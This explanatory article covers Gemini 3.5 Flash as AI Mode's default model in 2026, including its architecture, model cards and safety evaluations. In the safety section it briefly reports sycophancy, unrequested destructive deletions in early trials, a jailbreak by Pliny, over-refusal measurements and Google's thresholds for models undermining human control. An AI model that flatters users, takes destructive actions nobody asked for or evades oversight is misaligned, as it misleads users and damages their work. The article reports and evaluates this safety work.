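# Gemini 3.5 Flash as the default model in Google Search's AI Mode

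## What did Google change in AI Mode in May 2026?

On 19 May 2026, at its annual developer conference, I/O, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode for all users worldwide. AI Mode is the part of Google Search where users ask questions in ordinary language and a language model writes answers with links to web pages. Users can ask follow-up questions without repeating the first one. Gemini 3.5 Flash remained the default until 12 November 2026, when Google replaced it with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

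### Some basic terms

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Given a question, the model computes a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats this on the longer text until the answer is complete. Engineers measure a model's speed in tokens per second, and Google charges developers per million tokens.

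Gemini is Google's family of language models, which can also take in images, audio and video. In the Gemini 3 generation, Pro is the larger and slower tier, Flash is the fast middle tier and Flash-Lite is the cheapest. (The Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements instead.) An agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as search or code. For example, one agent Google announced in May keeps looking for apartments that match a renter's requirements and notifies the renter when it finds one.

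The default model is the one AI Mode uses when the user has not picked another. Changing it affects everyone who never opens the model menu, so it reaches far more people than adding a model to the menu does. Some questions may still go to a different model, depending on their difficulty or type.

AI Mode also differs from ordinary search results and AI Overviews. An ordinary results page is mainly a ranked list of links. For some questions, Google adds an AI Overview to that page, which is a model-written summary that the user did not specifically ask for. On its product page, Google describes an Overview as "a quick snapshot of key info" and AI Mode as the place to explore further and ask follow-up questions.

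In January 2026, Google began letting mobile users go straight from an AI Overview into AI Mode with their context intact. Tapping "Show more" to finish reading an Overview now opened AI Mode's chat interface, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026). On 19 May, Google said users worldwide could move from an Overview to a conversation on both desktop and mobile. People can therefore end up in AI Mode without intending to, which matters for the usage figures below.

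### What Google announced

Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the company's post on the Search news from I/O, announced that Gemini 3.5 Flash was the "new default model in AI Mode for everyone globally", starting that day. Users didn't need a subscription or have to join a waiting list. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, reported that the change applied in every country where AI Mode was available. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, noted that the model also became the default in the Gemini app, the company's separate chatbot.

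Most of the other Search features Google announced that day were due later or limited to fewer users. Google said it would give everyone custom layouts and interactive visuals, built in code by the model for a particular question, over the summer. Agents that monitor the web in the background would also arrive in the summer, first for subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra, the company's paid plans. Trackers and other small custom apps would follow "in the coming months", starting with subscribers in the United States. A redesigned search box, which accepts files, images, videos and browser tabs as well as text, began rolling out immediately. The new default model was one of the few changes that every AI Mode user got at once, and probably the least visible, since it didn't require any change to the screen.

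Google described 3.5 Flash as its newest Flash model, "delivering sustained frontier performance for agents and coding". A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given date. Most people do not think of agent tasks and coding as searching. Google did not say in the Search post that AI Mode's answers would become more accurate or arrive sooner.

Google had been more direct about search itself when it made Gemini 3 Flash the default in December 2025. It wrote then that the model would let AI Mode handle the most complicated questions "with greater precision" and without losing speed. The change of emphasis in May makes some sense because Google was also launching agents and custom-built pages, which depend on a model that can plan and write code. But it leaves unclear whether people asking ordinary questions should have noticed any improvement.

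### What the usage figures leave out

Alongside the switch, Google reported that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users one year after its debut, and that its queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) repeated both figures and added that queries across Search as a whole had reached an all-time high in the previous quarter.

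Neither number gives the volume of questions. Doubling every quarter compounds to at least sixteenfold growth over four quarters, or eightfold if a year of data allows only three quarter-on-quarter comparisons. Google did not give the starting figure, so the volume could have doubled several times and still be small next to ordinary Search.

Readers can't calculate the number of daily queries from the number of users. If a billion people each asked one question a month, AI Mode would receive about 33 million questions a day. If they each asked three a day, it would receive three billion, or ninety times as many. Both cases fit the announcement. Queries per day would be more useful for estimating the new model's workload or what it cost Google to run.

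Google did not define a monthly user in the two posts, so it is unclear whether the billion includes people who tapped through from an AI Overview once and never returned. Nor did it say how many follow-up questions a typical conversation contains. PPC Land (2026) later cited Google's figures from the time of I/O, which put AI Mode queries at roughly three times the length of conventional ones. This suggests that people use AI Mode for more complex questions, though longer queries may also just be more conversational.

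The figures also cover the year before the switch. AI Mode reached a billion monthly users on earlier models, so the number is evidence that AI Mode was already popular, but it doesn't measure how people received Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Did all of Google Search now run on this model?

In May 2026, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode, not in all of Search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026), published the next morning, has a headline that suggests the broader change, but its first sentence correctly says that Google was using the model to power AI Mode. Google's announcement was also easy to misread, because it said the company was "upgrading Search with Gemini 3.5 Flash" before naming AI Mode later in the same sentence.

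Google announced no new default model for AI Overviews in May 2026. When it launched the Gemini 3 family in November 2025, it at first used a router, software that picks a model for each question, to send only the most difficult Overview questions to Gemini 3, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. On 27 January 2026, Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews worldwide. Its announcement, *Just ask anything*, did not specify which tier of Gemini 3 it meant. The timeline in PPC Land's later article also lists the January change to AI Overviews and the May change to AI Mode separately.

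Google has said so when a new model reached both AI Mode and AI Overviews. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google made that model the default in AI Mode and also began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions. Google made no such statement about 3.5 Flash at I/O.

Google said in May 2026 that it was bringing 3.5 Flash's coding abilities "right into Search" for custom layouts, so the model may have been used beyond its role as AI Mode's default model. The announcement does not support the claim that it took over AI Overviews or the ranking of ordinary links.

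### Which models came before and after

Gemini 3 Flash was the last default model Google announced before May. It became the default on 17 December 2025, according to jetstream.blog's *AI Mode Now Defaults to Gemini 3 Flash* (2025). Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Flash For Google AI Mode* (2025) notes that this was less than a month after the first Gemini 3 model arrived in AI Mode. Users in the United States could also choose the larger Gemini 3 Pro from a menu, and paying users had higher limits.

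Google kept adding new models to AI Mode after May, but for several months only paying subscribers could select them. The first was Gemini 3.7 Flash on 14 August, for Pro and Ultra subscribers searching in English (Schwartz, 2026, *Gemini 3.7 Flash rolling out in Google Search*). Subscribers worldwide could select Gemini 3.8 Flash from the model menu on 2 September, the day Google released it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash*). Argon, the first Gemini 4 model in AI Mode, followed on 13 October, also for paid subscribers (Southern, 2026, *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode For Pro & Ultra Subscribers*).

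Google made two changes to AI Mode within three days in November. On the 10th, it opened Gemini 4 Carbon to subscribers of Ultra, its more expensive plan. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Carbon had daily usage limits and a minimum age of 18, and that Google gave no timeline for cheaper plans. On the 12th, Google replaced the default model for everyone with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) says Google promised better handling of typos and of several requests in one question, and answers that draw on a wider range of websites.

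The most recent addition, Gemini 4 Neon, has been available alongside Hydrogen to Pro and Ultra subscribers since 3 December, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the menu now directs subscribers to Hydrogen for routine questions, Neon for questions that need more analysis, and Carbon for the hardest tasks.

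| Date | Model | Place in AI Mode | Who could use it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | Default | Everyone | jetstream.blog |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Option | Everyone in the US | Google |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Default | Everyone | Google |
| 14 August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Option | Pro and Ultra, in English | Schwartz |
| 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Option | Pro and Ultra | Schwartz |
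| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Option | Pro and Ultra | Southern |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Option | Ultra | Keverenge |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Default | Everyone | Southern |
| 3 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Option | Pro and Ultra | Schwartz |

The table omits Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google released on 21 July 2026 as an improved version of 3.5 Flash, because there is good evidence that it did not become the default in AI Mode. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) is the model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's properties. It lists the products that use the model, including the Gemini app, the business products and the developer tools, but neither Search nor AI Mode.

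A smaller model released the same day, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did go into Search. Rajan Patel of Google said in a reply, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), that Search would send it only some queries, depending on what the user asked. That makes it an addition to the models behind Search. Patel did not call it a new default, and Google did not specify which parts of Search would use it.

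Robby Stein, the vice president who announced 3.7 Flash for Search, did not say whether it would also become the default, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search*. But it would have been odd for Google to sell access to the model in one language while quietly giving it to everyone in all languages, and the same applies to 3.8 Flash and Argon. Gemini 3.5 Flash therefore probably stayed the default for all 177 days from 19 May to 12 November. This inference relies on Google having announced no other default during that period, since the company does not publish a log of which model answered which question.

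In December 2025 and May 2026, Google gave its newest Flash model to every AI Mode user on the day of release. It did not do this with 3.7 or 3.8 Flash. As of 11 November, free users were still getting Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default since May, although Google had since released 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, Argon and Carbon.

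## What is Gemini 3.5 Flash, and how was it tested for safety?

Gemini 3.5 Flash is a reasoning model that accepts text, images, audio and video and responds in text. Most of the official information about it is in its model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a short document from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The card lists limits of 1 million input tokens and 64,000 output tokens. Google's developer page, also titled *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), gives the exact figures as 1,048,576 and 65,536.

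A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so a search question and a few dozen web pages would fit easily. But a model may not use that much text well. On one long-context test, 3.5 Flash averaged 77.3% at lengths up to 128,000 tokens but scored only 26.6% at one million. The model can't produce pictures or sound, but it can write the code for the interactive visuals that Google promised for Search.

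The model can generate intermediate reasoning, called thinking tokens, before it answers. Developers control how much it generates by setting the thinking level to minimal, low, medium or high. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash*, minimal means no thinking for most queries. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommends minimal for chat and quick factual answers, and high for complex problems. Google set the default to medium, which is faster and cheaper than high, the default in the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash.

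The thinking level matters when reading any claim about this model, because a test run at high can differ a lot in quality, speed and cost from an answer generated at minimal. The default for developers is medium. The model card lists AI Mode among the products that use 3.5 Flash, but doesn't give the thinking level AI Mode uses.

### What the chain of model cards discloses

The card has almost no information about how Google built 3.5 Flash. For architecture, training data, hardware and known limitations, it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which covers the model Google based 3.5 Flash on. That card describes the hardware but refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for nearly everything else. The references end there, because Google describes 3 Pro as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier model.

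Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer (explained below). Google trained it on public web documents, code, images, audio and video, along with licensed data, AI-generated text, and data from users of Google products where its terms and their settings allowed. Google removed duplicates, filtered out pornographic and violent material, and honored robots.txt, the file in which website owners list pages that crawlers should not visit. Later training used examples of instructions, human preferences, and reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs.

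It is unclear how much of this also describes 3.5 Flash, because Google doesn't specify what "based on" means. The phrase could mean that Google continued training an existing network, or that it trained a new one to imitate an older model's outputs, a method called distillation. There also seems to be a copying error in the Gemini 3 Flash card, which refers to "Gemini 3 Pro Image", an image generator, where it should describe Gemini 3 Flash's training data.

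The known limitations at the end of the chain are hallucinations, occasional slowness and timeouts, and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. Google's developer page gives the same cutoff for 3.5 Flash. (*Model Drop* (2026), a launch review in the newsletter Handy AI, gives January 2026, which is probably a mistake.) The model's built-in knowledge was about 16 months old when it became the default in AI Mode. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, called the cutoff "bizarrely obsolete". An old cutoff matters less in a search product, which can give the model current pages, than in a chatbot relying on its built-in knowledge. Google moved the cutoff to March 2026 with Gemini 3.6 Flash.

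Google has not disclosed:

- the number of parameters, either in total or in use for each token
- the number and size of the experts
- the amount of computation that went into training
- what data or training methods it added between Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash

*Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, likewise lists parameter count, training data and methods, and architectural details as undisclosed. Google does name the broad types of training data, but it is much vaguer about quantities. In a public summary of Gemini's training data, Google (2026) gives the amount of video only in broad bands, the largest being anything over 1 million hours.

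### How a mixture of experts works

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training and uses in its calculations. An ordinary, "dense" model uses all of them to process every token. A transformer has many layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, lets a token take in information from the tokens around it. The second, a feed-forward network, processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters.

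A mixture of experts changes the second part:

1. Engineers replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts.
2. They add a small router, which gives every expert a score for each token that arrives.
3. The layer keeps only the few experts with the highest scores and skips the others.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results, weighted by score. With two experts, the output for a token x is g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x), where E₁ and E₂ are the experts and g₁ and g₂ are their weights.
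5. The token moves on to the next layer, where another router makes a new choice.

The routers learn to make these choices during training. They are separate from the software that decides which model should answer a search question, although engineers use the word "routing" for both. The experts don't usually match human subjects such as law or chemistry.

An example with invented numbers shows why the design is useful. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters that every token uses, plus 64 experts with 3 billion parameters each, counted across all layers, for a total of 202 billion. If each token uses two experts, only 16 billion parameters are active. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so this one does about 32 billion operations per token, compared with 404 billion for a dense model of the same total size. Doubling the number of experts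 to 128 raises the total to 394 billion parameters but barely changes the computation per token.

Google describes this as separating a model's total capacity from its computation and serving cost per token. A larger model still needs more memory, because the chips have to keep every expert loaded in case a token uses it. Outsiders can't work out the total size of 3.5 Flash from its speed or price, because a fast model could be quite large if each token uses only a small part of it.

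### How Flash became the middle tier

In June 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) recommended 2.5 Flash for "cost-efficient thinking" and "well-rounded capabilities". Eleven months later, the suggested uses for 3.5 Flash were agentic workflows, coding and "multi-week enterprise processes". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2026) now recommends Flash-Lite for high-volume tasks that need low cost and quick responses.

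The Batch's article compares 3.5 Flash more to Sonnet, the mid-tier model from Google's competitor Anthropic, than to Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Google charges three times as much per token for 3.5 Flash as for Gemini 3 Flash. Mowshowitz concluded from the cost that 3.5 Flash was "not a true 'flash' model".

Google had already reported that Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so *Model Drop* isn't quite right to call 3.5 Flash the first Flash model to beat the previous Pro. But Google had released the stronger Gemini 3 Pro a month before 3 Flash, whereas in May 2026 no Pro model on the market was stronger than 3.5 Flash. Google's best Pro model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 3.5 Flash beat it in 10 of the 13 rows of the model card's benchmark table that have a score for both. This created a problem for Google's safety assessment, which had previously relied on Flash being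 weaker than Pro.

### Content safety results

Google DeepMind compared 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash on five automated tests. Three measure how often a model breaks Google's content policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content such as content that promotes suicide, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The other two measure the tone of the model's refusals and how often it refuses without good reason.

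| Automated test | Change from Gemini 3 Flash | Better direction | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text policy violations | -3.9% | Down | Improved |
| Violations across several languages | -2.6% | Down | Improved |
| Violations with image input | 0% | Down | Unchanged |
| Tone of refusals | +8.9% | Up | Improved |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.8% | Down | Slightly worse |

The signs are easy to misread because the May card explains only the one for tone. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash card states that a negative number on a safety test means fewer violations, and in July Google DeepMind labeled the better direction for every row in the 3.6 Flash card. The last row is the most confusing. Lower is better according to the July labels, but Google describes the row as measuring the ability to respond to borderline prompts, which suggests that higher is better.

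Google reports the changes in percentage points but doesn't publish the underlying rates. A fall of 3.9 points could mean that violations dropped from 5% to 1.1% of the test prompts, which would be excellent, or from 40% to 36.1%, which would be alarming. Google says its staff checked the flagged responses by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". This is reassuring if true, but it also suggests that the automated scores are fairly noisy.

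The small rise in unjustified refusals also seems to conflict with the launch post, in which Google wrote that 3.5 Flash was less likely to refuse safe queries by mistake. But that sentence follows a remark about stronger safeguards for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so both could be true if mistaken refusals fell on those subjects while rising slightly overall. The increase of 0.8 points is small beside the 10.4-point fall that Google reported between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, although Google warns that results in different cards aren't directly comparable.

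Google also had people test the model through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. The testers were specialist teams from outside the group that developed the model. They found that 3.5 Flash met the child safety thresholds Google requires before a launch, and that it was similar to or better than Gemini 3 Flash on content policies in general. They also looked for problems outside those policies, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison, and found "no egregious concerns". The card doesn't give the number of testers or attempts, or any examples of what they tried.

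Users noticed some weaknesses that the five automated tests don't cover. Mowshowitz reported a "catastrophically bad" result on a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He also quoted Caleb Withers, who found in a few early trials that the model made overconfident assumptions and then took destructive actions nobody had requested, such as deleting items from a to-do list. Withers's evidence is anecdotal and comes from Antigravity, Google's tool for developers, not from Search. But sycophancy would be a problem in AI Mode, where people often phrase questions in a way that suggests the answer they hope for.

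The card for Gemini 3.5 Flash refers readers, through the card for 3.1 Pro, to two main risks listed in Gemini 3 Pro's card. The first is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Mowshowitz noted that Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, broke 3.5 Flash as usual. The second is that the model may get worse over a long conversation. A test result for this would be useful because AI Mode encourages follow-up questions, but the 3.5 Flash card doesn't include one.

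### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

For the most severe risks, Google uses a separate process. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, about a month before the launch. It covers four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations
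- AI research and misalignment, meaning models that speed up AI development or undermine human control

In each area, Google defines one or more thresholds. At a Critical Capability Level, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if Google took no precautions. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches one of the two levels for AI research if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. So far there are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to understand its situation and get around oversight.

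Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level as an early warning that a model may reach that level before its next full assessment. Google can still release a model that crosses the threshold, but it has to examine how close the model is to the critical level and decide how to respond.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a full assessment. For cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and estimated how much AI could reduce the cost of each stage. It then gave Gemini 3 Pro hacking challenges at the level of an experienced professional. The model solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older hard set, but completed none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. For weapons, Google tested the model with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had experts try to get more information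 from it than they could find on the web. Independent groups also ran their own tests.

Google does this before the first release of a new frontier model. It requires a new full assessment of a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Under the framework, versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

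### Did Gemini 3.5 Flash need its own full assessment?

Google was confident that Gemini 3.5 Flash was unlikely to reach a critical level in any area its safety framework covers. It reasoned that Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model, had not reached one. Although 3.5 Flash "excels at agents and coding", Google judged that it added no meaningful capabilities or material performance gains in those areas. Earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, so Google ran additional tests in that area and found that 3.5 Flash was still below the critical level.

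This argument is weaker than the one Google made for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, when it relied on the Pro model's results because Flash was "less capable" than Pro. Google couldn't say that about 3.5 Flash, and the claim isn't in the model card. Google instead had to argue that a model could be better than 3.1 Pro at many useful tasks without being materially better at dangerous ones.

| Flash model | Date of card | Basis for the frontier safety conclusion |
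| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | Less capable than 2.5 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Less capable than 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | No material increase over 3.1 Pro in relevant areas, plus cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | No material increase over 3.1 Pro in relevant areas, plus cyber tests |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own full assessment |

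There is a decent case for Google's approach, since it had fully assessed 3.1 Pro only three months earlier. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), that assessment focused on Deep Think mode, an option for harder problems, and 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert thresholds in every area except cyberattacks. Google sets those thresholds early to leave a "safety buffer", so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment for every release. The buffer no longer applied to cyberattacks, where Google did extra testing.

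AI research is harder to dismiss, because coding and long tasks are the abilities that matter there. In Google's July figures, 3.5 Flash scored 49.7% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, compared with 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. On DeepSWE, which tests long software projects, it scored 37%, compared with 12%. Tripling the DeepSWE score looks like a "material increase" in a relevant ability. Google could reply, probably correctly, that the critical levels for AI research are extremely demanding, and that a model which completes 37% of a set of software tasks is nowhere near replacing a research team. But the card has no AI research results for 3.5 Flash, and Google's card for 3.1 Pro doesn't give the alert threshold, so readers can't tell how much room was left below it.

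The card also doesn't mention the Tracked Capability Levels. Google assessed 3.1 Pro in February, before these levels existed, so that assessment can't have formally ruled them out. Yet Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the PDF version of the card, links to version 3.1 of the framework, which includes them. Google may well have checked them internally, in which case it could have added a sentence saying so.

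The cyber testing also gets only one sentence, which gives no scores, doesn't describe the tests, and leaves unclear whether 3.5 Flash itself crossed the alert threshold. Two months later, Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, announced a security version of the model and wrote that AI agents were finding vulnerabilities faster than defenders could fix them. The specialized version makes cybersecurity an area where readers could reasonably expect more than one sentence, though it doesn't show that the ordinary model was dangerous.

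Later evidence mostly supports Google's conclusion. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a full assessment of a model that descends from 3.5 Flash and is much stronger at coding, scoring 65.3% on DeepSWE. In August, 3.7 Flash reached no critical or tracked level and stayed below the alert threshold for AI research, so 3.5 Flash was very likely below these levels in May.

However, 3.7 Flash did cross the alert threshold for CBRN weapons, which 3.1 Pro had not. Some experts got accurate and usable information from it at every stage of the two scenarios they tested, although they had to steer it a lot. Google's models therefore used up the safety buffer in this area too at some point between February and August. The published results don't show whether this happened before or after 3.5 Flash. It may have been after, since 3.6 and 3.7 Flash have more recent training data. Changes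 to the tests could also have contributed. When Google revised the framework in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came out below a CBRN alert threshold that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached under the previous version.

Critics have objected more to the lack of detail than to the conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, called the 3.1 Pro card "thin" and complained that Google had run the frontier safety tests without giving details. This matters more for 3.5 Flash because its card relies on the 3.1 Pro card. The 3.1 Pro card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for further details, and that model is two removed from 3.5 Flash.

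*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a staff member of the research organization GovAI, is more favorable. It welcomes the tracked levels and the clearer account of when Google reassesses new versions. But it finds that the framework still depends on Google's internal judgment, with limited external accountability, and doesn't specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. The decision on 3.5 Flash illustrates the problem, because it depended on whether an improvement was "material", a word the framework leaves to Google to interpret. Google acknowledges in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

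Google was probably right that 3.5 Flash was below the critical levels, but it didn't publish enough in May for anyone outside the company to check. A short table of results by area, like the one it published for 3.1 Pro, would have answered most of these questions.

### Was there a safety document at launch?

*Model Drop* goes further, accusing Google of releasing 3.5 Flash without publishing a safety card or committing to a date for one. This appears to be false. Google's index of *Model cards* dates the 3.5 Flash card to 19 May 2026, the day of the launch. The date column covers both publication and updates, so 19 May could be the date of a revision, but the card would still have existed by then. The reviewer may have written the post a few hours before the card went online. The post also faults Google for not disclosing its "Preparedness Framework" classifications, but that framework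 is OpenAI's, not Google's.

There was an earlier reason for the suspicion. In April 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises to the US government and at international summits. Google's timing has since improved. The index also dates the cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash to the months in which Google released those models. But 3.5 Flash lacked a detailed assessment of its own. Its card refers readers to the 3.1 Pro card for more on frontier safety, whereas the card for 3.7 Flash links to a full report on that model.

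## How does AI Mode use the model to answer a question?

In AI Mode, the model typically breaks a question into several searches, which Google's ordinary search systems run. It then writes an answer from the pages and data they return. Google has documented these general steps but published few figures, such as how many searches it runs or how much text the model receives.

Suppose a parent types: "We're choosing between Town A, Town B and Town C for a week in March. We have a toddler and no car. Which would be easiest?" The answer depends on trains, buses, weather, opening dates and places to stay in three towns, so someone using ordinary search results might need a dozen queries. The towns and the details about them below are invented.

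### From one question to ten searches

Users can ask by text, voice, image or PDF, according to Google's help page for AI Mode. They can also opt into Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode draw on their past searches and on apps such as Gmail and Google Photos. The parent forgot to mention where the family lives, but an old train booking in Gmail might supply the starting point. Without a starting point, the model can only partly answer the question about the journey.

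The next step is query fan-out, which Google's guide for website owners defines as "a set of concurrent, related queries generated by the model". In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent weeds. Fan-out can therefore add topics the user didn't mention, such as avoiding chemicals, as well as split the question into parts.

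For the family, the model might write ten searches:

- three on reaching each town by public transport and getting around it with a stroller
- three on what a toddler can do in each town in March
- three on places to stay near each town's station
- one on March weather in the region

Google runs the searches in parallel, so the family doesn't have to wait for ten searches in a row. Nikola Todorovic, a director of engineering at Google Search, said in a podcast (transcript at Search Engine Journal) that the system "forks", retrieves results for several queries at once and brings them back to the original question.

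The figure of ten searches is a guess. Search Engine Journal mentions outside estimates of 8 to 12 for a typical question, which Google hasn't confirmed. The number probably varies with the question, and it also depends on the model. Reid (2025), Google's head of Search, wrote in *Google Search with Gemini 3* that Gemini 3 would allow "even more searches" and find relevant pages that earlier versions had missed.

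Outsiders have also tried to work out how the model chooses its searches. Hall's *What is query fan-out?*, a vendor's guide, relies on a Google patent application that describes instructing a language model to write different types of query, some to compare options, some to explore a subject and some to help with a decision. This fits the family's question well, since "Town A or Town B with a toddler" compares options and "getting around Town C without a car" explores a subject. But Hall goes too far in treating the application as a description of "exactly how query fan-out works", because companies apply for patents on many things they never use.

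### Finding the pages and giving them to the model

Google's core ranking systems retrieve pages for each search from its index, the catalog of web pages it has visited and stored. Todorovic called the ranking under AI Overviews "old school" and described the AI summary as a feature on top of it. He said AI Mode, which is less of an add-on, has its own fan-outs and new infrastructure but still runs on Search.

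A page can appear in AI Mode only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The website must also be included in Google's AI features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. If a bus company publishes its timetable in a form that Google can't crawl, AI Mode can't use it, even with a better model.

AI Mode also uses data that doesn't come from ordinary web pages. The help page refers to "multiple data sources", and the guide for website owners mentions product listings and information about local businesses, some of which the businesses supply to Google directly. In the example, the opening hours of a swimming pool might come from its business profile. Google doesn't specify on either page which sources it uses for which questions.

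The system then gives the retrieved material to the model, a step known as grounding or retrieval-augmented generation. Google describes it as a way to improve the quality, accuracy and freshness of answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash's training data ends in January 2025, so it doesn't include this year's train timetable, for example, but the model can use the timetable to answer a question if the system retrieves it.

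Even with grounding, the model can fill gaps with what it learned in training, called its parametric memory. PPC Land describes the answer as coming from retrieved material "rather than from parametric memory alone". Relying on memory is fine for some questions. Todorovic agreed with the podcast's host that a language model doesn't really need a search to name the capital of France. It is riskier for the family, since a bus route the model learned in training may no longer exist.

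It is unclear how much of each page the model receives. Todorovic said AI Overviews combine text from sources, including snippets and titles, with additional context from the pages. He didn't give a similar description for AI Mode, which could use whole pages, selected passages or both.

### Reasoning, writing and links

The model can then use thinking tokens to work through the material. Suppose the searches find the following:

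- Town A has a direct train and the best reviews, but its aquarium and beach bus don't open for the season until April.
- Town B takes an hour longer to reach, but it has an indoor pool and a playground within walking distance of the station.
- Town C has the cheapest rooms, but the nearest station is 8 miles away and there are few buses.

Probably no single page compares the three towns for a family like this one. The model has to take into account that the positive reviews of Town A describe summer visits, and that the lack of a bus matters because the family has no car. It also has to rank a longer train journey above a week with little to do. A system that only summarized the most positive pages would probably recommend Town A.

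The model then writes the answer. It might recommend Town B, compare the towns in a short table, and suggest checking the pool's hours before booking. According to its guide, Google shows "prominent, clickable links" to pages that support the information. The guide doesn't specify whether the model chooses these links while it writes or another system matches them to the text afterwards, so a link doesn't prove that the model took a particular sentence from that page.

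According to Google's help page, AI Mode may show a set of web links instead of a written answer if confidence in the quality or helpfulness of an AI response is too low. Google doesn't publish how often this happens or how it measures confidence.

If the parent asks "What if it rains all week?", AI Mode can run new searches and combine the results with the earlier conversation. Google doesn't make clear whether the model can also search again on its own within one answer, for example to find other attractions after learning that the aquarium is closed. A model trained for agent tasks should be good at this. The simplest version of the example assumes a single round of searches.

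### A token budget for the example

The amounts in this table are assumptions. Google has not published averages for AI Mode.

| Item | Assumed amount | Approximate English words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searches | 10 | – |
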